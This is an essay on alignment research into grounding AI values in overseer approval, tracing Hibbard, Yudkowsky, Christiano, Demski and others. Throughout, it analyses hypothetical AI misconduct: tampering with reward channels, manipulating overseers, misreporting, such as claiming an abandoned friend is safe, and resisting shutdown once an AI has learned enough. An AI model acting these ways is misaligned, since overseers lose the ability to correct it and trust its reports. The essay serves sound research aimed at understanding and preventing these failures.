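# Grounding AI values in human approval, and the incentive to influence the overseer

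## What it means to ground an AI's values in human approval

One proposal in AI safety research is to define good behaviour for an AI system as what its human overseers approve of. An overseer is the person, group or trusted system whose judgement of the AI's behaviour is used to train or direct it. Approval is the rating the overseer gives an action, taking into account the consequences the overseer expects. An AI system built this way has oversight-grounded values, meaning values based on what overseers approve or would endorse rather than on a goal fixed in writing beforehand.

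The proposal's worth depends on whether approval is easier to model than values are to specify, and whether approval becomes worth manipulating once a system works to obtain it. A design can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a system with an accurate model of what pleases an overseer can use that model to win the overseer over.

### Where an AI's values can come from

The most obvious approach is to write the goal down. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, from 1942, forbid a robot to harm a human being and rank obedience and self-protection below that. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He worried that a machine would look for loopholes in its laws, as a very clever lawyer might. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem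 for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give two further reasons for doubting written goals. The first is that human values are very specific, so a goal that leaves one of them out can go badly wrong. For example, a future in which a single happy experience repeats until the end of the universe contains a great deal of happiness, but most people find it repulsive because nothing in it varies or grows. The second is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

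Developers can also let training produce the goals instead of writing them down. They define a score and adjust the system until it scores well. This does not guarantee that the finished system aims at the score, or at what the developers meant by it. A system that scored well by giving polite answers may have acquired something like concern for the user, or only a habit of polite phrasing.

Under the approval proposal, a person's judgement remains the standard. The overseer can rate situations that no rule-writer foresaw, and can change ratings that turn out to be mistaken. In practice, this approach is not clearly distinct from plain reward optimisation, because developers usually give the system the overseer's judgement as a score. A system trained on approval may therefore end up with goals that its overseers never approved of.

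### Reinforcement learning and the reward model

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the agent. At each step, it observes something about its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action given everything it has observed and done so far. The rule may involve chance, in which case it assigns a probability to each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

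Since actions have delayed effects, the agent usually maximises a sum over time in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts about 90 per cent as much as the same reward now, and at γ = 0.9 about 35 per cent as much. At γ = 0, only the present step counts. The discount factor matters for manipulation because influencing a person tends to take effort now and bring reward later.

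Everitt and Hutter sort systems by where the reward comes from. A programmer can write the reward function into the code before launch. A person can watch the agent and reward it directly. Or the agent can get its rewards from another component, which uses data from people to keep learning what they want. Everitt and Hutter call this component a reward predictor, but the more common name is reward model.

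Because human attention is scarce, people rate only a sample of an AI system's outputs, or say which of two they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model can then score millions of outputs that nobody will read, and the policy is trained on its scores. Everitt and Hutter note that this lets people give richer feedback than a single number, such as demonstrations. But the policy is then trained on predictions of the overseer's judgements, and a capable agent may find it easier to exploit errors in those predictions than to do the task. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a reward predictor learns from books that happiness is good but cannot tell a genuine smile from a fake one, and the agent persuades its supervisor to have a smile painted on.

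Fresh ratings offer some protection here. If people rate the painted smile poorly, the reward model learns to score it lower, and the agent has to find a new trick or do something useful. This protection lasts only while the ratings come from people. If an agent gains control of the channel that delivers the ratings, people no longer influence the training, and the reward model learns from whatever ratings the agent supplies.

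### What the word "approval" can cover

Suppose an AI assistant summarises a long insurance contract and leaves out an important exclusion. The customer skims the summary and clicks the thumbs-up, which is actual approval. Before sending the summary, the assistant might have estimated a 90 per cent chance of that click. This estimate is predicted approval, and the assistant could also make one for drafts it never sends. Approval after ideal reflection is the hypothetical rating the customer would have given after reading the whole contract and thinking about it, which in this case would have been poor.

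Philosophers have versions of the reflective idea. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the view that asking what is right is really asking where our present way of deciding would lead if we extended it, for example by knowing more. This standard is attractive because the missing exclusion would count against the summary under it, but it is awkward as a training target because it comes with no data. Developers can only estimate it from judgements that people actually make, so the estimate includes their mistakes. Even reflective approval is still a fact about people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* separates actions that humans consider good from actions that are good in some objective sense, whatever most people think, and leaves the objective sense aside because nobody can yet give it to a machine as a target.

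It also matters whether the overseer rates outcomes or acts. Hibbard's later design, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), rates outcomes. The system simulates possible futures and uses its model of each living person to score them between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it then works towards the future with the highest average score. An overseer who rates acts judges only the next step. They may give a good move a low rating because they cannot see its purpose, even if they would have been very pleased with the result, so rating acts limits the system to what its overseer can appreciate. Rating outcomes is much harder for the overseer, who must evaluate a whole future. The system may also have shaped the opinions of the people in that future, including the overseer. Rating acts does not entirely remove this problem of influence, since a misleading description of an action can also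 earn it a good rating.

### Incentive, ability and intention

Talk of an AI "manipulating" people conflates three claims, about incentive, ability and intention, that need different evidence. The set-up creates an incentive to influence the overseer when a change in the overseer's judgement, or in the record of it, would raise the quantity the system maximises. Ability depends on what the system knows and can do. The system intends to influence the overseer only if it chooses an action because of the effect it will have on the overseer.

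An imaginary case from Everitt and Hutter shows the difference between incentive, ability and intention. A city puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and the AI learns what residents want from a web form. While trying out improvements to the form, the AI discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. Soon it approves all its own actions, including the submission of those approvals. It had an incentive to do this from the day the city switched it on, because extra favourable entries would always have raised its score, but it gained the ability only when it made the discovery. Whether it ever had the intention depends on why it made the entries, which the log of submissions alone would not establish.

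An agent's ability to influence its overseer tends to grow with its general competence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a simple agent may just associate high reward with doing what people want, while an agent that understands the world better may work out that tampering with the reward yields more. Marcus Hutter warned in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human "teachers". He thought any intelligence superior to ours would be capable of this.

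The two works disagree about what a capable agent would do if it could hack its reward signal directly. Hutter expected it to hold back, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because the hack would probably not help it survive in the long run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also recognizes a danger to the agent, since humans who noticed the hack would switch it off, but concludes that the agent would wait until it could prevent them. Hutter's comparison seems the weaker argument. It shows that tampering is risky for the agent, but a risk that the agent can reduce by becoming more capable is more a reason to delay tampering than to avoid it.

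Intention is the hardest of the three to establish. A policy may flatter people because flattering answers got high ratings in training, even if nothing in the system represents changing the user's opinion as a goal. Everitt and Hutter offer a related, precise distinction. An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt its training data if it favours a corrupting policy because the corrupted data will mislead the reward predictor into giving high rewards. It has an indirect incentive if it favours the policy for any other reason, so that the corruption is a by-product. Their test compares the agent's own valuation of the policy with its valuation of an otherwise identical one, with the same probabilities for actions and observations, that sends different data to the predictor. An outside observer seldom has access to these valuations. Influence on an overseer therefore does not by itself prove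 that a trained model intended it, and a model that shows no influence may still have had an incentive but lacked the capability to act on it.

### From smiling faces to approval-directed agents

The argument over approval as a source of values goes back to Hibbard's 2001 article. He wanted to give machines emotions instead of laws. Engineers would build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw some of the risks and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

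In a 2006 draft chapter on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked whether a superintelligence built according to the proposal would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought this scenario contradicted itself because the machine had to be clever enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that the machine's cleverness was irrelevant. The trained recogniser is the machine's standard, and the machine would keep using it even where it departed from what the programmers meant. Nobody would have corrected the machine about molecular smileys during training, because it could not yet make any.

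By then Hibbard had revised his design, in 2004, so that people's agreement would keep retraining the recogniser, which brought the design closer to approval in the sense used here. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, and in *Magical Categories* (2008) he added an argument that applies even if the recogniser is perfect. Suppose it picks out exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so the design appears to work. Once the machine is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

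These are separate failures, and they match the two questions about approval. The machine that makes molecular smileys has learned the wrong concept, while the machine that fixes people's faces in smiles has learned the right one and then tampered with the people who display it. Hibbard's reply partly addresses the smileys, since a recogniser that keeps learning might get the chance to be corrected, but it doesn't address the faces. Hibbard later acknowledged this problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writing that his 2001 proposal might cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. He suggested scoring futures by the values people hold now.

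Hibbard remained optimistic that machines could learn human values. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn them. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, answered that "capability does not imply motivation". That is a good answer if the machine already has some other goal. Oversight-grounded designs are meant to close this gap between capability and motivation by using the learned model of people's judgement to choose the machine's actions.

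The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a wider family of such ideas as "indirect normativity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that we may not know what we truly want or what is morally right, so it would be better to delegate part of the work of choosing values than to guess from our present understanding. *Indirect normativity*, Pablo's reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The entry also lists an April 2012 formalisation by the researcher Paul Christiano.

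In 2014 Christiano proposed a more modest design, the approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the overseer rates actions, nobody has to evaluate the entire future of the universe, and the reflection might last only a few hours. Christiano expected such an agent to be easier to define than one with a fixed goal, and less vulnerable to its designers' mistakes.

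## The objection that approval only moves the learning problem

Christiano's hope that approval would be easier to define than a fixed goal depends on approval being something definite that the agent can learn to estimate. Critics doubt that it is. Their relocation objection is that defining good behaviour by approval replaces the problem of specifying values with the equally hard problem of modelling approval. The version below combines different critics' arguments into the strongest case possible.

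1. A system with oversight-grounded values acts on a learned model of its overseer's approval, because no overseer can rate every action.
2. The system behaves well only if that model matches what a well-informed and reflective overseer would approve of, including in situations unlike any the overseer has rated.
3. Developers cannot say what "well-informed and reflective" means without making the value judgements that they could not write down in the first place.
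4. Developers cannot get the answer from ratings alone. Ratings include the overseer's mistakes, and they fit the hypothesis "this is good" no better than the hypothesis "the overseer labelled this good".
5. Whatever developers must add to the ratings is as hard to supply as a written specification of values.

Therefore, grounding values in approval leaves developers with a problem as hard as the one they started with.

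Some people deny premise 1 because they think that training on approval need not produce a system that aims at approval. Others deny premise 2 because they think an overseer can correct a rough model along the way, or premise 5 because they think it is easier to predict judgements than to define values. Designs that keep a system from influencing its overseer mostly do not address the argument, since a system without such influence can still learn the wrong thing from its ratings.

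### Which overseer, and after how much thought

Suppose an AI system proposes closing a rural clinic and spending the money on an air ambulance. The official who oversees the system might approve after an hour with the cost figures, disapprove after a week with the clinic's patients, and approve again after a year studying medical statistics. "What the overseer would endorse" is therefore undefined until someone specifies which version of the official counts. Asking the official to choose does not settle this, because an hour may seem like enough to the official after an hour but not after a week. Any rule for choosing between the versions is itself a judgement about what improves a person's thinking. If approval must settle that judgement too, someone must again specify whose approval, and the same problem recurs without end.

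Philosophers have long worked on the same problem. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) gives the name "Ideal Advisor" views to theories on which a person's good is whatever their fully informed self would want their actual self to pursue. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind these views: that a person's good must connect with what moves that person, and that informed motivations are better than uninformed ones. The two can conflict, because the more knowledge and thinking time a theory gives the advisor, the less the advisor may resemble the person who has to live with the advice.

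Christiano's proposal leaves the same choice open. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer may hypothetically use powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and hindsight. Each of these aids can change the rating. With hindsight, for example, the overseer rates how a gamble turned out instead of whether it was wise. But leaving the aids out would limit the system to what its unaided overseer can appreciate. Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* that a learned imitation of the overseer would have the same limit, for example when judging plans for an unfamiliar technology.

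In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) considers a system that predicts what its operators would decide after hearing many moral arguments. To save effort, it might search directly for the arguments that would bring them to a stable view. Soares warns that a powerful search could find arguments that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. The developers would want to allow only valid arguments, but defining a valid moral argument begs the question. People can't reliably label the arguments either, because a sufficiently persuasive invalid argument may also persuade them to call it valid.

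The regress matters only where the idealised versions of the overseer disagree. The insurance customer in the earlier example would reject a summary that omits an important exclusion, whether after ten minutes of careful reading or after ten years. Soares similarly thinks that a system that models its operators' intentions may be good enough for a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then awaiting instructions, but perhaps not for goals that the operators themselves do not understand. Premise 3, that developers cannot define a reflective overseer without making the original value judgements, is therefore strong for a system that will settle the long-term future but much weaker for one whose overseer rates only the next step of a familiar task.

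### Copying the overseer's mistakes

Even a perfect model of a real overseer's approval would reproduce the overseer's mistakes. Soares gives the example of an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The operator's AI system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. The operator may then prefer the outcome in which the friend was abandoned, although most people who knew the facts would not. If so, a system that acts on a perfect prediction of the operator's approval will abandon the friend. More ratings from this operator would not help, because the prediction is already correct.

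The standard also depends on how developers phrase their questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that asking people whether they prefer A or B may give less accurate answers than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. Two teams with the same overseers but different questions could therefore train their systems towards different standards.

An obvious remedy is to work out which of the overseer's judgements are mistakes and correct for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not reveal this. They represent a person by a reward function R, which captures what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and lapses. Someone who has observed the person's policy π perfectly knows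 only that

p(R) = π.

For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, since a planner could ignore the reward function and always output that behaviour. For example, an overseer who approves a misleading summary might want accuracy but read carelessly, or might read carefully but want brevity.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do at every moment. A person with the opposite of their true wants, and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it receives, would also behave in the same way, and this explanation is about as simple as the true one.

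An AI that chooses the wrong explanation can perform badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the gap between the value an AI achieves and the best value it could have achieved. For any policy the AI follows, at least one candidate reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how people go wrong, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them. Because giving a rating is also behaviour, the result supports premise 4, that ratings alone are not enough. It gives much less support to premise 5, that what is missing is as hard to supply as a full specification of values. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions simple. They also observe that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people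 already share some of these assumptions.

In the comments on her post *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Jessica Taylor and a reader argued about this gap between what people do and what they want. The reader proposed training a model on a large set of human preferences to predict people's judgements, and pointed out that children manage to infer values. Taylor agreed that this would be reasonable if "human values" meant what people would say about their values across situations, but she uses the term for what people want as agents, which they sometimes misstate. Anyone can tell whether a machine has washed the dishes without breaking them, she argued, but nobody can check its estimate of human values the same way, because values are states of mind. The reader replied that a species that produced both Jains and the Mongols of Genghis Khan's time probably does not have its values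 so deeply built in.

Taylor says her definition assumes that the brain contains one or more approximate utility maximisers (systems that choose whatever they expect to score highest by some measure). A critic can reject that assumption and still accept that people sometimes say things they do not mean, which shows that approval and values can differ, but not that they differ often.

### "Good" and "labelled good"

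Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) argues that no set of labels can separate "good" from "labelled good by the overseer". His example is an AI that learns to build bridges. In the simplest design, a neural network learns to recognise successful bridge-building from camera footage, and the AI tries to produce footage that the network accepts. It could do this by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Developers could stage this trick, label it a failure and retrain the network. But they would have to think of every such trick in advance, and the AI may keep learning after the network has stopped.

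Demski then considers a better design, in which the AI first learns a model of the world, trained only to predict accurately. A separate classifier then learns from labelled examples which states of the modelled world count as building a bridge. The video trick should now fail even if no developer anticipated it, because the AI's own model contains a screen and no bridge.

This design has a different fault. The AI's model of the world can include the people who labelled the examples and what they did, so the classifier can learn either "a bridge is going up" or "this is one of the situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building". This labelling hypothesis matches the labels by definition, so it is always at least as accurate as the intended one, and more accurate wherever the labellers made a mistake. Demski means it to cover only the situations that people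 actually recorded and labelled, not those they would have labelled.

Negative examples help a little against the video trick, but they cannot fix this problem. If developers label a new case negative, the labelling hypothesis predicts the negative label. No example can count against the hypothesis, because it would need both a positive label, so that the hypothesis classifies it as positive, and a negative label, to show that this classification is wrong.

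The advantage that mistakes give the labelling hypothesis can be measured. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 situations and got 30 wrong, always in the same way, for example by accepting unsafe bridges that look sturdy. A standard way to compare hypotheses is to count the bits needed to state each one, then add the bits needed to record the labels once the hypothesis is known. The labelling hypothesis already covers the mistakes, so the labels cost it nothing extra. The "good" hypothesis must treat the mistakes as noise. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the extra cost per label is

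H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For e = 0.03 this is about 0.194 bits per label, or 194 bits for 1,000 labels. The "good" hypothesis is therefore favoured only if it is more than 194 bits simpler than the labelling hypothesis. That margin is small, about the information in 24 typed characters, but it grows with the data, to about 1,940 bits for 10,000 labels with the same error rate. The margin applies only if the mistakes are systematic, because neither hypothesis could predict random mistakes and both would need the same number of extra bits to encode them.

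Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, doubts that the "good" hypothesis would start out any simpler than the alternative. He imagines a model that watches video and answers questions about what will happen next. The good version works out what will happen and puts it into words. Another version works out what the people who supply the training answers would say. Both need the same model of the world. In Christiano's illustration, that model takes a trillion bits, and translating it honestly into language takes 10,000 more. Predicting the people takes only 1,000 more, because a good model of the world already includes them. If someone is going to blackmail Alice and the people supplying answers would miss it, the second version conceals the blackmail that the honest one would report.

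On these figures, the honest version is 9,000 bits behind even with no labelling mistakes. If it were instead 9,000 bits ahead, systematic errors in 3 per cent of labels would cancel the lead after about 46,000 labels. Christiano concludes that if developers keep collecting data and do nothing about the mistakes, they will end up with the version that predicts people, however favourable the starting point.

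Description length is only a rough guide to what a real network learns, because training does not search directly for the shortest hypothesis. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many of the more optimistic machine learning researchers expect to find a way to get capable models to report their beliefs honestly. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* considers whether a model might learn human values while learning to predict the world, before anyone gives it feedback about them. Feedback would then only need to identify a concept the model already had, which could take few bits. Wentworth thought it plausible that this would be enough for alignment, but put the chance at only about 10 per cent.

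### Asking people about the system's hypotheses

Demski's proposed fix is to have people judge the system's hypotheses, and to have the system predict those judgments when it chooses between hypotheses. He was not sure exactly how this should work. In one version, people classify invented cases, including some set in imaginary worlds where nobody evaluates bridges. A sound bridge in such a world still counts as a bridge under the intended hypothesis, but not under the labelling hypothesis, because nobody there has labelled it. When people say it is a bridge, their answer counts against the labelling hypothesis.

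Invented cases probably do not solve the problem, since people's answers to them also fit a slightly different hypothesis, "whatever the people outside the story say about it". Somebody has to notice and reject that hypothesis, so feedback on hypotheses matters more than feedback on further cases. To get this feedback, the AI must explain its learned model in terms people can understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box". Giving the feedback also takes more of people's time, and they can misjudge a hypothesis just as they can misjudge a bridge.

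The system must also choose useful questions. Arbital's *Inductive ambiguity* discusses a related scheme in which people tell the system which of several possible categories they meant, or supply new pictures that tell the categories apart. It uses an old story about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. All the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day, so the program learned to recognise dim pictures instead. Soares worries that a system unsure about human happiness could ask about wind patterns one week and elevation the next, and that the programmers might have stopped paying attention by the time it asked whether happy people need to have brains.

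Christiano's own fix is to train the model to learn both an honest way of answering and a way of predicting people's answers, and to require the two to agree on a set of questions that people answer reliably. This requirement rules out most possible models of human behaviour, which saves about as many bits as it takes to specify the honest method. A more careful labelling process, using camera footage, many people and help from AI systems, then finds cases where an ordinary labeller makes mistakes. Those cases count against the model that only predicts the ordinary labeller's answers.

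A model that predicts the careful process would still fit all the labels. Christiano's illustrative figures give the honest model a 1,000-bit advantage over it, under assumptions he calls "somewhat-heroic". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with Christiano, identified numerous problems with the scheme and ways to patch some of them.

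### Why uncertainty about values does not settle it

Developers may not need the right definition at the start. They could build an AI that is unsure what people value and treats human behaviour as evidence of it. If its programmers tried to switch it off, it would conclude that it had probably misunderstood them, and would let them do so. Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this may fail.

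Suppose the AI gives equal probability to three possible goals. Fully achieving the right one is worth 1, and fully achieving either of the others is worth 0. If the AI picks one and pursues it, the expected value is 1/3. If the humans know the right goal but would achieve only 0.6 of its value on their own, letting them switch the AI off is worth 0.6, so the AI prefers that to guessing. But it could instead watch the humans until it was sure of the goal and then pursue that goal itself, which is worth nearly 1. Once the AI has learned all it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that expects to reach this point has a reason to resist being switched off now.

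Making human behaviour uninformative would not help, because the AI defers to humans only if it believes they act on the right goal, in which case their actions are informative. If no evidence could resolve the remaining uncertainty, the AI averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had a fixed goal.

None of this would be a disaster if the AI's rule for learning from people led it to the right goal. Yudkowsky worries that nobody knows how to write such a rule. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the point with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so that is all it will learn from people.

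The argument about switching off applies less directly to an approval-directed agent, which resists its overseer only if it predicts that the overseer would rate resistance highly. But it also needs a rule for turning evidence about people into predicted ratings, and if that rule is wrong, more evidence will not correct it. Being unsure how the overseer would rate an action is no protection if the agent is trying to predict the wrong overseer.

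### Equally hard, or only unsolved

If anyone who could model approval could also easily specify values, that would be a good reason to think modelling approval is as hard as specifying values. This seems plausible for a complete theory of what an ideally reflective person would endorse, since such a theory would amount to a specification of values. It is much less plausible for a model that is just good enough to choose the next step while people can still correct it.

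Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, thinks the shortest rule for learning human values from all available evidence is plausibly much simpler than the shortest direct statement of those values. He adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for such a rule. His view supports the claim that the learning problem is unsolved, but counts against the claim that it is as hard as stating the values directly.

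Taylor's obstacles are similar. An AI may use different concepts from ours, which makes it hard to identify what in its model corresponds to something people care about. Many human desires also refer to the person who has them. Alice wants food in her own stomach, so a helper who shares her goal must aim to feed Alice and not himself. Taylor says that nobody has worked out a general theory of this kind of translation. One commenter on the post thought that any serious general AI would have to understand such things anyway. Taylor replied that the difficulty is getting the AI to act on what it knows.

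That reply partly changes the subject, because the relocation objection is about whether developers can identify the right standard, not whether an AI that knows the standard will care about it. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* accepts that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, never thought the problem was merely getting AI to understand human values. But Barnett recalls that they also considered those values seriously difficult to identify. If language models now make this easier, the relocation objection loses force, even if getting an AI to care about the values remains hard.

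*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a stronger case for pessimism. It argues that facts about behaviour cannot establish what ought to happen, that no consistent formal object can fully represent human values, and that any encoding of values will fail to fit the new situations that advanced AI creates. It concludes that specifying values is ill-posed as a complete solution to alignment. If that is right, approval models and written goals are both incomplete, but one could still be much more useful than the other. Approval models have a practical advantage because the overseer can keep adding ratings as new situations arise.

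Another reader of Taylor's post thought that developers would avoid most of the difficulty by building an AI that does what they ask and checks with them when the stakes are high or the request is unclear. The developers could then correct their instructions as they went along. This is the most direct challenge to premise 2, that the system needs a model of what a reflective overseer would approve of in every situation. But it works only if the system lets its developers correct it. In 2015, Soares found no complete proposal for ensuring that, and Taylor reports little progress since.

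## The reply that predicting approval is an easier and safer problem

Christiano argues in a 2014 essay that approval is easier to learn than values are to write down, and that an agent that has learned approval badly should do less damage than one with a slightly wrong goal.

### Arthur and Hugh

The essay calls the overseer Hugh and the approval-directed agent Arthur. Arthur's rule is to take the action a with the highest value of

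E[R(a)],

where R(a) is Hugh's considered rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure about, including what Hugh would say.

Christiano accepts that under this approach the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. If the winning move in a chess game is a queen sacrifice that Hugh would mistake for a blunder, Arthur will not play it. Hugh may still want Arthur's help, because a cheap, fast machine can make many decisions in the hours Hugh would need for one.

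How Arthur gets his estimates depends on what kind of AI is available. With a system that answers questions in ordinary language, developers could ask it how Hugh would rate an action after a few hours' thought. With a system that handles only exact mathematical statements, they would have to define approval as a calculation. Christiano also describes an agent that learns from examples. It predicts Hugh's rating of each action, takes the action with the highest predicted rating and records what it observes next. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, which the agent uses to update its predictions.

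Christiano was less comfortable with learning from examples, and would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high. He later noted that this case most resembles systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Language models fit more than one of his categories, since they learn from examples but can also answer questions about Hugh in plain English.

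### Approval as something to predict

Christiano expects any sophisticated AI to be good at predicting what its overseer will approve of. He thinks an AI that could not do this would probably be well below human level at acting in the world. Even a weak reasoner could learn that the overseer, Hugh, tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

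He grants that data on approval are scarcer than data on cause and effect, but regards this as a typical AI problem. As an example, he describes a function he had written to choose between two methods at each step of an optimisation, using a simple rule that performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" and others "use method B", and trained a model to predict his label. The model could then choose the method or ask him for more labels.

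This is a good answer to the claim that approval is too complicated to learn, but a weaker one to the worry that the agent will learn the wrong thing, such as what the overseer happened to label as good. In the software example, Christiano could also run both methods and see which worked better, but many judgements can't be checked this way.

Christiano partly answers the question of which version of the overseer counts. He suggests using what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. The results of a few hours of thought are easier to predict than those of years, and less likely to be strange. Christiano worried that after very long reflection he might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. A few hours of thought would avoid most of these problems, but would make Hugh only a little wiser.

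### The bridge

Arthur can predict Hugh well and still choose badly if Hugh gives ratings in the wrong way. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. He also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will collapse. Suppose the alternative is a long detour, and Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. The expected ratings are then

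crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives across. He would do the same at a 49 per cent risk of collapse, because these ratings identify only the action most likely to be best and don't measure how bad a mistake would be.

Hugh can fix this in two ways. He can rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, so that a reckless crossing gets a low rating even when the bridge holds. Or he can make his ratings reflect how good or bad the results are. Suppose he rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the detour d. Arthur then takes the detour only if d is above 0.99, so he would still cross the bridge if Hugh rated the detour 0.95. If Hugh thinks a collapse is 10,000 times as bad as the delay, he should rate the detour 0.9999, and Arthur will then cross only when the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both methods,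 which is easier if he understands what Arthur is thinking.

The example partly supports the relocation objection. A rating of 0.9999 expresses a value judgement about delay and death, and Arthur could not have inferred that judgement from a list of best actions. Hugh would still have to make a value judgement if he rated Arthur by what Arthur knew, because he would have to weigh the risk against the delay himself. So the overseer has to put values into the ratings, and ratings that leave values out can be dangerous even if the agent predicts the ratings perfectly. But Hugh only has to compare a few outcomes he can picture for one decision, which is far less work than specifying human values in general.

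### Inert or dangerous

Christiano thinks approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Christiano expects Arthur, the agent, to work half-heartedly and Hugh soon to notice. A system with a badly specified goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, the only loss is that some of Arthur's intelligence goes unused.

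Christiano discusses one exception, in which the developers' definition of "Hugh" accidentally picks out another intelligent being. This being would have reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to the real Hugh, because otherwise he would notice the mistake and fix it. Christiano thinks a botched definition is more likely to fail harmlessly than to pick out a rival as intelligent as Hugh.

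His remedy for deep misunderstandings is that Hugh can approve of the action "consult Hugh". This works well at the bridge, since Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates a quick phone call at 0.99995, Arthur will call him before doing anything else. But Arthur calls only if he knows he is unsure. If Arthur is wrongly certain that the bridge is sound, he expects a rating of 1 for crossing and has no reason to call.

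Approval-direction also commits developers to little in advance. Someone who builds an agent with a fixed goal may unintentionally also fix its way of making decisions, its starting assumptions or its attitude to infinity. Arthur can change any of these, and even his overseer, if Hugh would approve. Developers could therefore start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together. Christiano says this requires only that each overseer approves of moving to a more powerful one and can recognise an appropriate improvement. The second condition is demanding because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, the new overseer might be a manipulator who had talked Hugh into handing over control.

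Stronger overseers also cost more. If rating an action costs ten times as much as choosing one, developers can afford to rate fewer than a tenth of the agent's actions. A learned model has to predict the rest of the ratings, so its errors matter more as the overseer becomes more expensive.

### Searching hard for a high rating

Errors that make ratings lower or vaguer would probably leave Arthur inactive. Errors that make ratings higher are more dangerous, because Arthur takes the action with the highest rating. Suppose his model of Hugh mistakenly gives a perfect rating to 1 in every 10,000 possible actions, and that these actions are harmful. If Arthur compares 100 actions drawn at random, the chance that at least one is misrated is about 1 per cent. If he compares 10,000, the chance is about 63 per cent, and at 100,000 it is above 99.99 per cent. When the set includes a misrated action,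 he will choose a harmful one unless a good action also has a perfect rating. His model is equally accurate in all three cases, but he encounters more of its mistakes when he compares more actions. This is reward-model over-optimisation, in which pushing the predicted score higher eventually makes the results worse.

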